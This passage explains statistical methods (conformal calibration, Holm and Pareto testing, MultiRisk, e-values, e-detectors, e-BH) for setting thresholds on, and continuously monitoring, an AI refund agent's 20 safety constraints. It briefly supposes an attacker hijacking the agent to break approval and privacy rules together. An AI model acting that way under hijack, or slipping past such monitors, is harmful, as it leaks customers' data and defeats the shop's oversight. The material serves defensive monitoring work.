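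To see why the looser limits are valid, suppose three of the four thresholds are unsafe. Before Holm's method certifies its first unsafe threshold, it can have certified at most the one safe threshold, so the limit is at most 10% / 3. The chance that any of the three unsafe thresholds has a p-value that low is at most 3 × 10% / 3 = 10%.

The guard missed only 3% of the leaks at a threshold of 0.6, but that threshold still fails because a guard with a true miss rate above 5% could easily do that well on 200 cases. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* that the setting that performs best on a calibration set may just have been lucky.

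Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) use Holm's method in Redline, a procedure for choosing faster settings for language models. The risk they limit is the share of prompts that the standard setting answers correctly and the faster one gets wrong. All the settings answer the same prompts, so their p-values depend on each other in unknown ways, but Holm's method is still valid. At several risk budgets, they could use a faster setting with Holm's method than with the equal split. They estimate that with eight candidates and a risk budget of 5%, a setting with a true risk of 3% needs about 1,000 prompts to pass at least 80% of the time.

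Holm's method can also be applied to the 20 monitors' p-values for a single message, but this doesn't make the any-violation alarm more sensitive. Its first limit is the same as the equal split's, so it flags a message only when the equal split does. It can then flag rules that the equal split misses, which helps when a message violates several rules at once.

#### Too many combinations

The example tests thresholds for one guard. With four candidate thresholds for each of 20 monitors, there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about a trillion, and correcting for that many tests would leave almost none of them certified.

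Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues developed *Pareto Testing* in 2023 to narrow the list of threshold combinations. It uses one part of the calibration data to discard any combination if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. The remaining combinations form the *Pareto frontier*. The method then tests these on the rest of the data, in order from the one that looks safest to the one that looks least safe, and stops at the first failure.

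Each test can use the full 10% without a correction. The method can certify an unsafe combination only if the first unsafe one in the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 10%. But one unlucky failure early in the list ends the search.

#### Certifying all constraints with the largest p-value

For each combination of thresholds, the shop has a p-value for each of its 20 risks. It can certify the combination only if the largest p-value is below the limit. It doesn't have to divide the limit by 20, because an unsafe combination has at least one risk that exceeds its budget. The combination would pass only if the p-value for that risk were below the limit, and the chance of this is no more than the limit itself.

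*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a system that answers questions in stages. A language model first answers on its own. If it is too uncertain, it tries again with retrieved documents, and if it is still too uncertain, it gives no answer. Two thresholds define "too uncertain". The share of wrong answers and the share of questions that need retrieval must each stay within a set limit. A pair of thresholds passes only if the larger of its two p-values is small enough, so the high-confidence guarantee covers both risks.

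Jia and colleagues still have to correct for the number of threshold pairs. They consider it wasteful to split the permitted failure probability equally, because neighbouring pairs make almost the same decisions. Instead, they use 40% of the calibration data to find a promising pair and assign it the entire probability. If the pair passes on the remaining data, they reassign its probability to the next looser pairs. In tests on trivia questions with two models, the share of wrong answers exceeded its target in fewer than 10% of 100 random splits of the data, consistent with the method's guarantee.

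The largest-p-value rule also has a drawback, because even a perfectly safe combination has to pass all 20 tests. If it has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it has only a 12% chance of passing all of them. The shop would need more data to make each test more reliable.

#### Whether the correction matters in practice

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with groups of questions in place of constraints. The models answer multiple-choice questions and abstain when they are too uncertain. To keep the error rate within a set limit in every group, such as hard questions, the researchers set a threshold for each group and divide the permitted failure probability equally among the groups.

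With a single threshold for all questions, the models exceeded the budget in up to 47% of trials after a mild shift in the mix of questions. With a separate threshold for each group of questions, two of the three models never exceeded it in 500 trials on one benchmark, but the share of questions they answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower.

Salem and colleagues describe the Bonferroni correction's observed effect on that result as negligible for this benchmark, which had only five groups. They keep the correction because the guarantee for all groups together depends on it. Removing the difficulty-based groups had a larger effect, raising the violation rate to 11%.

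That is a sensible reason, since even 500 trials without a violation are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, and results from a benchmark with five groups are weak evidence about 20 constraints. But the reason applies less well to the default version, which uses the same data at several levels of the hierarchy. Its guarantee therefore holds only up to an extra error, which was below 1% on average but about 34% in the worst case.

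The correction also needs little extra data for this kind of promise. Suppose the shop allows a 10% error rate and accepts a 10% chance of being wrong. It can certify one group after 22 cases without an error, because 0.9²² is just under 10%. With five groups it needs 38 error-free cases per group, and with 20 groups it needs 51. This number grows much more slowly than under the equal split for the next-case promise, where going from one monitor to 20 raises the minimum from 19 cases to 399.

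### Calibrating on the largest score

The shop can avoid splitting the budget for the next-case promise by treating all 20 scores on a message as a single number. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, use this idea to predict whether drones and aircraft will meet their requirements. For the shop's monitors, it works as follows:

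1. Collect messages that break no rule, and divide them into two sets.
2. In the first set, find each monitor's largest score. This is the monitor's *scale*.
3. In the second set, divide every score by the monitor's scale, and keep only the largest of the 20 results for each message.
4. Sort these largest results. With K messages, the joint threshold is the result at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up.
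5. Raise an alarm on a new message if any of its scaled scores exceeds the joint threshold.

If the new message is harmless and exchangeable with those in the second set, its largest scaled score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. So the chance that this score exceeds the joint threshold and causes any false alarm is at most 5%.

The second set needs only 19 messages, because 0.95 × 20 = 19 and the threshold is then the largest result. The number of monitors doesn't affect this minimum, since each message contributes one number.

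The method also adapts to the dependence between the monitors without anyone having to model it. The table shows two extreme cases, assuming plenty of data and scaled scores that vary in the same way for every monitor:

| | Equal split: each monitor | Equal split: any monitor | Largest score: each monitor | Largest score: any monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 0.25% | 4.9% | 0.26% | 5% |
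| Identical scores | 0.25% | 0.25% | 5% | 5% |

If the scores are independent, the equal split and the largest-score method are almost equivalent. If the scores always agree, the equal split produces only a twentieth of the permitted 5% false-alarm rate. The largest-score method uses the full 5%, so its thresholds can be lower and catch more violations.

#### What it costs

A threshold based on 19 messages is valid but unreliable, because the next-case promise only covers the average false-alarm rate over many calibration sets, which is 5%. A single set has a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) of giving a rate above 5% and a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) of giving one above 10%. With 999 messages, the rate will usually be between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

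The other drawback is that the individual rules become less precise, because one erratic monitor can raise the threshold for all the others. Suppose the privacy guard occasionally gives harmless messages very high scores, which raises the joint threshold to 1.6. Another monitor has a scale of 0.2 and almost never exceeds it on harmless messages. It now raises an alarm only above 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, so it misses a real violation with a score of 0.3. If the shop can't improve the erratic monitor, it can calibrate that one separately and give it its own share of the 5%.

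#### Which error it controls

Because the calibration messages break no rule, the method limits false alarms only. The monitors could miss every violation without breaking the promise.

To limit misses, the shop has to calibrate on messages that break a rule. The any-violation alarm misses such a message when its largest scaled score is below the threshold. With 19 violating messages, the shop can take the largest scaled score from each, set the threshold at the lowest of these, and raise an alarm at or above it. The chance of missing the next violating message is then at most 5%, if it resembles the 19. The 5% limit doesn't cover identifying which rule was broken, because the monitor that raises the alarm may be the wrong one.

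The two calibrations can conflict. If the harmless messages require a threshold of at least 1.2 and the violating ones require at most 0.9, no single threshold meets both requirements. The shop then needs better monitors, or people to review the messages that score between 0.9 and 1.2.

### Filters in order of priority

So far, every alarm has had the same consequence. In practice, the shop might hold a message for human review if it may leak data, but only ask the agent to rewrite it if the tone is wrong. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for a sequence of filters with different consequences like these.

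Each filter has a score, a threshold, an action and a cost. The system checks the filters in a fixed order of priority. The first score above its threshold determines the action, and if no score is too high, the system returns the original output. The loss for filter j is:

Lⱼ = (cost of action j) if scores 1 to j − 1 are within their thresholds and score j is above its own; otherwise 0

The loss therefore counts only when the output passes the earlier filters. Each filter has a limit on its average loss, and the goal is to minimize the average cost of the outputs that pass every filter.

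#### Choosing the thresholds

Raising a filter's threshold reduces that filter's loss because it stops fewer outputs, but more outputs then reach the later filters, which can increase their losses. Joshi and colleagues therefore set the thresholds in order, making each one as low as its budget allows.

Suppose the shop has 99 past messages and each action counts as 1 against its budget. The budget is 0.10 for holding a message and 0.20 for rewriting one.

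1. Choose the lowest privacy threshold for which (number held + 1) / 100 is at most 0.10. The shop can hold nine messages. The "+ 1" stands for the next message, whose loss is unknown, so the method assumes the worst.
2. Set those nine aside. Among the other 90, choose the lowest tone threshold for which (number rewritten + 1) / 100 is at most 0.20. The agent can rewrite 19 messages.
3. The remaining 71 messages pass both filters.

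If costs vary, the method needs an extra adjustment. The privacy threshold depends on the calibration messages but not on the next message, so the next message isn't fully exchangeable with the others when it reaches the tone filter. While setting the tone threshold, the method therefore recalculates the privacy threshold with a smaller budget, which is 0.09 instead of 0.10 if costs range from 0 to 1. The recalculated threshold is at least as high as the original, so it lets at least as many messages through to the tone filter. The method sets the tone threshold using those messages, but still uses the original privacy threshold in operation. With more filters, it repeats this adjustment at several levels.

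A simpler version, MultiRisk-Base, uses plain averages from the calibration data without these precautions. It has no guarantee, and Joshi and colleagues construct cases in which its risk is arbitrarily large for any budget.

#### What the theorem guarantees

The full method provably keeps every filter's expected loss within its budget if the next case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, the losses have known limits, and the budgets are achievable. Because this guarantee only covers the average, it doesn't bound the chance that one calibration set leads to an excessive loss, or the chance that the next message sets off some filter.

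A second part of the theorem limits how much of each budget the method leaves unused, under further conditions such as continuous scores and costs above zero. With costs between 0.5 and 1 and 500 calibration cases, the unused part is at most 0.003 for the first filter, 0.011 for the second and 0.035 for the third. The limit roughly triples with each further filter, so for a 20th filter it is more than four million, which is too large to be useful. The budgets would still hold, but the theorem would no longer show that the method makes good use of them.

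#### The experiment with three constraints

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter language model's answers to questions from a safety dataset. The first two scores came from Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta. One averaged the probabilities of content about violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and self-harm, and the other averaged those for non-violent crime, defamation and privacy. The third score was the answer's *perplexity*, which is high when the language model assigned its words low probability. If any score was too high, the system replaced the answer with a short refusal.

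The researchers had a separate model rate how unhelpful each answer and refusal was, and used these ratings as the costs. They used 500 cases for calibration and 500 for testing, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They varied one budget at a time from 10% to 50% of the maximum cost and kept the other two at 10%.

The measured losses stayed close to all three budgets. The answers that passed the filters also had a lower average cost than those from three versions of Learn Then Test, which used an equal split. MultiRisk-Base did almost as well as the full method, so the extra precautions made little difference with 500 cases. The comparison with Learn Then Test is hard to interpret because that method provides the stronger, high-confidence guarantee, which usually requires more cautious thresholds.

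A more serious limitation for the shop is that the constraint losses only measure the helpfulness lost by stopping an answer. A harmful answer with a low score passes every filter and adds nothing to any of the three losses, so the budgets don't limit how many harmful answers the system gives. The shop could add the harm from missed violations to the objective as a penalty for returning the original message, but MultiRisk only tries to minimize the objective and doesn't guarantee a limit on it. MultiRisk is a good way to control how often the shop holds or rewrites messages, but Learn Then Test is more suitable for limiting missed violations.

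### Predicting violations before they happen

The same calibration methods can warn of a violation in advance. For example, the shop may want to know at noon whether the agent is likely to stay within the daily cap and all the other rules until midnight.

Zhao and colleagues start with a model that predicts the rest of the run. From its predictions, they calculate a margin in signal temporal logic, using the smallest margin across the rules to cover them all at once.

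They then check how much such predictions overestimated the margin in the past. Suppose the shop has noon predictions for 99 earlier days. For each day, it subtracts the actual margin from the predicted one, and then it sorts the differences. The 95th smallest is $900. If today's predicted margin for the cap is $1,500, the shop can claim with 95% probability that the actual margin will be at least $600. To cover all the rules together, it would do the same with the smallest scaled margin.

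This direct method is precise, but a negative lower limit doesn't show which rule is responsible. Zhao and colleagues therefore also calibrate on the largest scaled error over all basic conditions and future times. This gives a lower limit for each condition and time, and all the limits hold together with 95% probability. With 20 conditions and five future steps, there are 100 limits. Splitting the 5% error allowance equally among them would require at least 1,999 calibration cases, while calibrating on the largest error still requires 19.

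Providing the explanation reduces precision somewhat. In one example, an aircraft had to stay above a minimum height, and the lower limit was meant to hold in 80% of runs. The test data differed slightly from the calibration data. Without a correction for this difference, the direct method fell short of 80%, while the largest-score method still reached it because its limits were more cautious than necessary.

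Another approach is to predict the margin for each rule separately and combine the results. *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes* (2022) trains a monitor for each formula, which returns an interval for the future margin. These monitors can be combined for formulas joined by "and" or "or" without retraining. For example, if the scaled margin is between 0.03 and 0.09 for the cap and between 0.08 and 0.30 for the reply deadline, the smaller of the two is between 0.03 and 0.09. The combined interval is right whenever both individual intervals are, so if each is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, the union bound keeps the combined error to at most 5%. The approach suits a team that often adds rules, but with 20 rules it again requires dividing the allowed error equally among them, which takes a lot of data.

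Intervals are less useful when the future could go in very different directions. If a manager may approve or refuse a $620 refund, one interval has to cover both outcomes and may be too wide to help. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (2025) addresses systems with several distinct kinds of future, again using intervals that contain the true margin with a stated probability.

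The lower limit is right in 95% of all runs, but not necessarily in 95% of the runs where it is positive. If the monitor gives half of all runs a positive limit, the 5% of runs with a wrong limit could all be in that half, so up to 10% of the runs that look safe could still break a rule. A negative limit means only that the monitor can't rule out a violation at the 95% level, not that one is likely.

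The rules also need deadlines, because Zhao and colleagues require formulas that can be determined true or false from a run of limited length. The shop can therefore include only the version of the payment promise that has a five-day deadline.

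## Watching many constraints over time

Thresholds that engineers set before launch are valid only while the agent and its customers behave as they did in the calibration data. A model update or a new kind of fraud can change their behavior, so the shop also has to watch whether the agent starts breaking its constraints more often. Most statistical tests are designed for only one look at the data, so the shop can't rely on repeating them at regular intervals for every violation rate.

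### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

Suppose the shop runs a test on each of the 20 constraints every hour, using that hour's runs. It splits a 5% error allowance equally, so each test has a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. If nothing is wrong and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

- in one hour, 1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 5%
- in one day (480 tests), 1 − 0.9975⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 70%
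- in one week (3,360 tests), over 99.9%

The shop could test all the data since launch instead of the latest hour. Consecutive tests would then mostly use the same runs, so false alarms would still add up, but more slowly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this by computing a lower limit for an average whose true value they knew. The limit was above the true average in about 10% of trials when they checked it once, as intended. But when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of trials in which it had been too high at some point soon passed 10%.

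Splitting the error allowance over time as well as over constraints would fix this, but later tests would get tiny shares. If each share is inversely proportional to the square of the test's number, the 720th hourly test, after a month, gets about a millionth of the allowance. Splitting over time also wastes data because it ignores the overlap between consecutive tests.

### E-values as bets

An *e-value* is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. Here the hypothesis is that nothing is wrong, for example that the agent breaks the privacy rule in at most 1% of runs. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis, as is a small p-value.

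*E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) explains this as a betting game. A statistician starts with $1 and, before each observation, spends all their money on tickets whose payoff depends on what happens next. Each ticket costs $1. If the hypothesis is true, a ticket's expected payoff is at most $1, so the statistician can't expect to make money, however they design the tickets. If the $1 has grown to $20, either the statistician was lucky or the hypothesis is false.

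The statistician's wealth over time is an *e-process*. Its expected value is at most 1 whenever the statistician stops, even if the decision to stop depends on everything seen so far. This leads to *Ville's inequality*, which makes continuous checking valid:

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the statistician plans to quit on reaching $20. If the hypothesis is true, the expected wealth can't be more than $1. A chance above 5% of reaching $20 would push it over that limit, since 0.05 × $20 = $1. Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, according to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning the casino's entire capital. The shop can therefore check the e-process after every run, forever, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising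 a false alarm.

The actual chance is usually lower, because some of the expected $1 comes from sequences that never reach $20, and some from the amount by which others overshoot it. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) derives an exact formula for monitoring that ends at a fixed time, which could let the shop use a slightly lower alarm level.

### A running test for one constraint

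To test whether the agent breaks the privacy rule in at most 1% of runs, the shop can bet that the true rate is 3%. After each run, it multiplies its wealth by the probability of the result at 3%, divided by the probability at 1%:

- the agent breaks the rule: 0.03 / 0.01 = 3
- the agent keeps the rule: 0.97 / 0.99 ≈ 0.98

If the true rate is 1%, the expected factor is 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is lower, the shop loses money on average. The table shows the wealth when violations occur at exactly the stated rate:

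| Runs | Wealth at 1% violations | Wealth at 3% violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $0.40 | $3.73 |
| 200 | $0.16 | $13.91 |
| 300 | $0.06 | $51.86 |

The typical delay depends on how fast the logarithm of the wealth grows on average. At a rate of 3%, it grows by 0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132 per run. Since ln 20 is about 3, the alarm takes roughly 3 / 0.0132 ≈ 230 runs. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, prove that for a broad class of problems including this one, no other e-value has a higher average logarithm when the bet is right.

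The shop can also bet on the wrong rate. If the true rate is 1.5%, a bet on 3% still gains money on average, but only because of rare lucky streaks. The average logarithm is negative, so the wealth usually shrinks towards zero, and the shop will probably never notice the increase. It can instead put $0.50 on 3% and $0.50 on 1.5%, and add up the results. The second bet would then bring the total to $20 after about 3,400 runs.

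#### Tests for deployed models

Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced this kind of continuous test for harmful changes in deployed models. Their method calculates an upper limit for the earlier error rate from labelled data collected before deployment, so that rate doesn't have to be known. It also calculates a lower limit for the error rate since deployment, and updates it as results arrive. This lower limit has to be valid at all times simultaneously, as an e-process is. The method raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level.

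The tolerance lets the method ignore changes that do no harm. In one experiment, a network that reads handwritten digits received blurred, shifted or scribbled-over images. Only the shift consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance, even though people can easily read a shifted digit. A test that looked for any change in the images could have raised alarms about all three.

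The method requires information about which outputs were wrong, although it can arrive late. For the privacy rule, this information comes from human reviewers or from a guard whose own error rate may change.

### Combining the evidence

With one e-process per constraint, the shop needs a rule for combining them. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) shows that the average of several e-values is always an e-value, however they depend on each other. The alarm level for 5% is 20, so if 19 of the agent's 20 e-values are close to zero, the other has to reach 400 to raise the alarm. It would have to reach the same level if the 5% were split equally among the constraints. But averaging also lets moderate evidence from several constraints raise the alarm. If five of the 20 e-values are 90, the average is at least 22.5.

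Multiplying e-values can give much larger numbers, but it is valid only if they are independent or if each has an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier ones. The bets on one constraint meet the second condition, so their factors can be multiplied from run to run. E-values for different constraints in the same run usually don't. Suppose two monitors are copies of each other, and each has an e-value of 20 with a probability of 5% and 0 otherwise. The average still has an expected value of 1, but the product is 400 with a probability of 5%, so its expected value is 20.

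Even when constraints are independent, multiplying their e-values can hide a violation. If one e-value is 400 and another is 0.001, the product is 0.4, so a constraint the agent rarely breaks cancels the evidence about one it often breaks. For 20 constraints, the average is the better default. Vovk and Wang consider rules that treat all e-values alike and remain valid under any dependence between them. They prove that whenever such a rule gives a result above 1, the average is at least as high.

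#### One shared record

Averaging e-processes as data arrives requires each one to be valid for someone who can see all the data, because whoever decides when to stop may use all of it. Suppose the payment log shows an attack at noon, but the privacy monitor only reads that day's messages overnight. Someone who sees the payment log can guess that the privacy e-process is about to rise and use that guess to decide when to stop. An e-process that is valid for someone who sees only the privacy record may not be valid for this person.

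Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, simulated a similar problem. They tested whether a series of yes-or-no events was random, using an e-process that is valid only if the decision to stop is based on a summary of the events. They stopped each simulation at the first five "no" results in a row, a pattern visible only in the raw data. The events were random, so the average e-value should have been at most 1, but over 10,000 simulations it was 1.39.

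Their remedy is to shrink such an e-process with an *adjuster* before averaging. One adjuster takes the square root of the e-process's highest value so far and subtracts 1, so a peak of 441 counts as only 20. This works because Ville's inequality limits how high the process ever goes, regardless of who is watching.

The shop can avoid this loss by calculating all 20 e-processes from one shared log. This makes the hypothesis stricter, because the privacy violation rate must be at most 1% given everything in the log. An agent that leaks data in 3% of runs on busy days and 0.8% on others might average 1%, but its rate on busy days would still violate the hypothesis. The added strictness is arguably an advantage. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) estimates a separate failure rate for each situation, such as rain or darkness for a camera system, because a single overall rate can hide a weakness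 in one of them. The shop could also set separate limits for busy and quiet days.

#### Combining p-values

If the shop only tests at times fixed in advance, it can use p-values instead. Several old and new methods combine them into one, and they differ mainly in the dependence they tolerate. The last two columns give the combined p-value in two examples with 20 constraints:

| Method | How it combines | Dependence it tolerates | One p-value of 0.001, the rest 0.5 | All 20 at 0.04 |
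|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Multiplies the p-values and compares the product with its known distribution | None | 0.46 | Below 0.000001 |
| Simes | Sorts them, calculates 20 × p / rank for each, and takes the smallest result | Some kinds of positive dependence | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Cauchy | Converts each to a value with a heavy-tailed distribution and averages these | Many kinds, approximately, if the result is very small | 0.02 | 0.04 |
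| Equal split | Multiplies the smallest by 20 | Any | 0.02 | 0.8 |

Fisher's method combines weak evidence well, but it fails badly if the constraints depend on each other. If all 20 monitors simply repeat one score, the correct value in the last column is 0.04, but Fisher's method reports a violation as nearly certain. The Simes and Cauchy methods both return 0.04. The Simes method also works under any dependence if the shop multiplies its result by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6, which raises the 0.04 to 0.14. Fisher's method is therefore a poor choice for the refund agent, whose rules overlap heavily. None of the four methods allows the shop to repeat the test every hour.

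### When only a pair changes

All these methods combine evidence about individual constraints, so they miss a change that leaves each constraint's violation rate the same. Suppose somebody finds a way to hijack the agent and make it break the approval rule and the privacy rule together, while an unrelated update makes separate violations rarer. The counts in 10,000 runs might be:

| | Before | After |
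|---|---|---|
| Runs that break the approval rule | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that break the privacy rule | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that break both | 1 | 50 |
| Runs that break at least one of the two | 199 | 150 |

Simultaneous violations have become 50 times as common, rising from 0.01% of runs to 0.5%. But each rule's violation rate stays at 1%, so both e-processes will usually keep shrinking. The any-violation rate falls, so a dashboard tracking it would show an improvement.

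To catch this, the shop has to record which rules the agent broke together in each run and keep a separate e-process for each pair. A bet on a joint violation rate of 0.5% against 0.01% multiplies the pair's wealth by 50 after a joint violation and by about 0.995 after any other run. With 190 pairs, one pair's wealth has to reach 190 × 20 = 3,800 to raise the alarm alone. Three joint violations are enough if they occur within about 700 runs, and at the new rate they take 600 runs on average.

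Combining the pairs into a single count would save work but lose most of the signal. If the other rules fail independently, the share of runs that break two or more of the 20 rules rises only from 1.7% to 2.0%. An e-process for that share would typically need over 9,000 runs to detect the increase.

The 0.01% is also an estimate. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a model learned from limited data almost certainly differs slightly from reality, so testing for an exact match reveals little. Its monitor therefore compares the system with a range of models. The shop could similarly test whether the pair's rate is at most 0.05%, but this would roughly double the typical delay, from about 560 runs to 1,170.

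Another option is to avoid specifying a rate. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) studies a method that pairs two series at the same moment, then at different moments, and compares the results. The shop would match the approval verdict from one run with the privacy verdict from another. Violations in these mismatched pairs can coincide only by chance or through slow trends, so counting them shows how many coincidences to expect. The method uses the complete record, so it suits a weekly review better than a live alarm.

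Tracking pairs can miss changes in larger groups. Three rules can start failing together while the three pair rates barely change. There are 1,140 triples, so the shop will probably have to track only the few that would matter most, such as identity, approval and privacy.

#### Multivariate control charts

Factories have long faced the problem of watching many related measurements. The classic tool is *Hotelling's T²*, which measures how far a set of measurements is from its usual average, taking their usual correlations into account. For two measurements with correlation r, which are z₁ and z₂ standard deviations from their averages, it is:

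T² = (z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the daily numbers of refunds and confirmation messages have a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above average, T² is 4.4, which is unremarkable. If refunds are two standard deviations above average and confirmations are two below, T² is 40. This combination is extreme, even though neither number is extreme by itself, because the two normally rise and fall together.

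The T² chart is designed to detect unusual values, not new correlations. The daily counts of approval and privacy violations are nearly uncorrelated before the hijacking, so T² is z₁² + z₂², with an average of 2. Afterwards, each count has the same average and spread as before, so T² still averages 2 and the chart shows only a few more extreme days. If the shop adds the daily number of joint violations as a third measurement, the change is obvious on the first day, because with 10,000 runs a day that number jumps from about 1 to about 50.

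A *multivariate CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart adds up deviations over time, so it detects small, lasting shifts sooner than T², which treats each day separately. But it has the same blind spot if the shop gives it only the individual counts. Both charts usually assume roughly normal measurements and known correlations. These assumptions are much more reasonable for the width of a machine part than for an event that happens once a day.

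### Changes that come late

The delays calculated above assume that the e-process still has its $1 when the change happens. If the agent first completes 5,000 runs at an acceptable privacy violation rate of 1%, the bet on 3% will have lost almost all of that dollar. The e-process then has to win back the loss before it can raise an alarm. A test that compares running averages, like Podkopaev and Ramdas's, has a similar weakness. If the rate rises from 1% to 3% after 5,000 runs, the average since launch takes another 5,000 runs to reach even 2%.

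The usual solution is to keep starting new bets. An *e-detector* adds fresh money before every run. Two common versions, with L as the factor for the latest run, are:

- *Shiryaev–Roberts*: new value = (old value + 1) × L
- *CUSUM*: new value = max(old value, 1) × L

The first adds a dollar each time, and the second tops up the wealth to $1 when it has fallen below that. Either way, one bet always starts at the moment of the change. The guarantee is weaker, because after t runs the expected wealth can be as high as t instead of 1. A false alarm will eventually occur, but with an alarm level of 10,000, the average time until it does is at least 10,000 runs.

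Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that having a finite average time to a false alarm conflicts with controlling the usual error rates. If nothing ever changes, a procedure with a finite average time to a false alarm, however long, is certain to raise one eventually. Anyone who waits for the first alarm and acts on it is then acting on a false one.

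They therefore measure the error relative to the expected length of monitoring, which they call *error over patience*. If the shop plans to monitor for at most 10,000 runs and accepts a 5% error over that time, it sets the level at 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005 per run. With 20 constraints, one constraint has to reach 20 / 0.000005 = 4,000,000 to raise the alarm alone.

That number looks hopeless, but wealth grows exponentially when the bet is right. They also describe a compromise that spreads a single dollar over all possible starting times, with less for later ones. This keeps the promise that a false alarm will probably never happen. The table gives rough delays for one of 20 constraints whose violation rate rises from 1% to 3% after 5,000 quiet runs:

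| Method | Limit on false alarms when nothing changes | Runs needed after the change |
|---|---|---|
| One e-process from launch | 5% over all time | 4,000 |
| One dollar spread over starting times | 5% over all time | 1,750 |
| E-detector | 5% over 10,000 runs | 1,150 |

For an agent that will run for months, the e-detector is the most practical option, and its delay doesn't grow if the change comes later within the planned period. The shop has to choose that period in advance, but its length has little effect on the delay. Planning for ten times as many runs would add about 175 runs to the delay.

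Detection delay also depends on the size of the harm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses another method for deployed models and finds that its expected delay is shorter when the model's average loss rises more.

### Finding out which constraints changed

An average or a sum can show the shop that something has changed, but an engineer needs to know which constraints to look at. Identifying them is harder because each one needs its own evidence. Suppose one of 20 e-values is 390, another is 20 and the rest are near zero. The average is 20.5, so the alarm goes off, but no constraint reaches the 400 needed to identify it individually.

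Requiring 400 for every constraint limits the chance of naming any constraint falsely. If the shop can tolerate an occasional mistake in a list, it can limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false names in the list. The *e-BH procedure* does this under any dependence. It looks for the largest number r such that at least r constraints have an e-value of 20 / (0.05 × r) = 400/r or more, and names the top r. Suppose the e-values are 150, 140, 120 and 110, with the rest near zero:

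| r | Required e-value | Constraints that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 |
| 3 | 133 | 2 |
| 4 | 100 | 4 |
| 5 | 80 | 4 |

The procedure flags all four, while a fixed requirement of 400 would flag none. Pairs of constraints can also be added as candidates. With 20 constraints and 190 pairs, the requirement becomes 4,200/r.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas apply this rule to e-detectors and call the result e-d-BH. They tested it on 100 simulated streams of normally distributed data, of which 10 or 50 shifted by half a standard deviation at step 101. The error allowance was 5% over 400 steps. The table shows how long each method took to name 80% of the changed streams, and how often it named any stream when nothing changed:

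| Method | False report within 400 steps | Delay, 10 changed | Delay, 50 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 steps | 77 steps |
| Fixed requirement for every stream | 3.1% | 104 steps | 112 steps |
| SHEREF | 5.9% | 77 steps | 68 steps |
| Separate charts, corrected for time only | 97.0% | 61 steps | 68 steps |

The separate charts resemble the common practice of giving every metric its own alarm. They detected changes quickly, but they raised a false alarm in nearly every simulation where nothing changed. e-d-BH outperformed a fixed requirement by more when more streams changed, because each stream with strong evidence of a change makes it easier to identify the next.

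SHEREF, a 2026 method by Lee, Chen and Li, was faster than e-d-BH, but it limits the false discovery rate only at times fixed in advance. An older method with that kind of guarantee, by Gandy and Lau, had an error rate of about 5% at each fixed time. But when Dandapanthula and Ramdas stopped it at its first alarm, 91% of simulations with no change had produced a false alarm. A team that reads a report every Monday can use SHEREF, but one that calls an engineer at the first alarm needs a guarantee that also holds at times not fixed in advance.

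These delays won't carry over directly to the refund agent. A rise from 1% to 3% in a yes-or-no outcome is a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations. The bound on the delay grows with the inverse square of the shift, so this change could take around six times as long to identify. In further simulations with correlated, heavy-tailed data and with counts, e-d-BH again identified changed streams sooner than the fixed requirement did. This is encouraging because violation counts aren't normally distributed either.

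Dandapanthula and Ramdas also compared methods that only detect whether something has changed. These usually raised an alarm sooner, especially when many streams changed, because they can combine evidence without identifying which streams changed. The shop can use both approaches on the same e-detectors. It can call an engineer when the sum of the e-detectors over the 20 constraints reaches at least 4,000,000, and use e-d-BH to list the suspects, though that list may still be empty when the engineer is called.

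The detection delay counts only runs with a verdict on whether the agent broke the rule. If reviewers check 200 runs a day, a delay of 1,150 runs is almost six days. The monitors' verdicts arrive much faster, but a rise in the violations they flag could also mean that a monitor has started making more mistakes. A sensible arrangement is to run the detectors on the monitors' verdicts and have people review a random sample of runs as soon as an alarm goes off.

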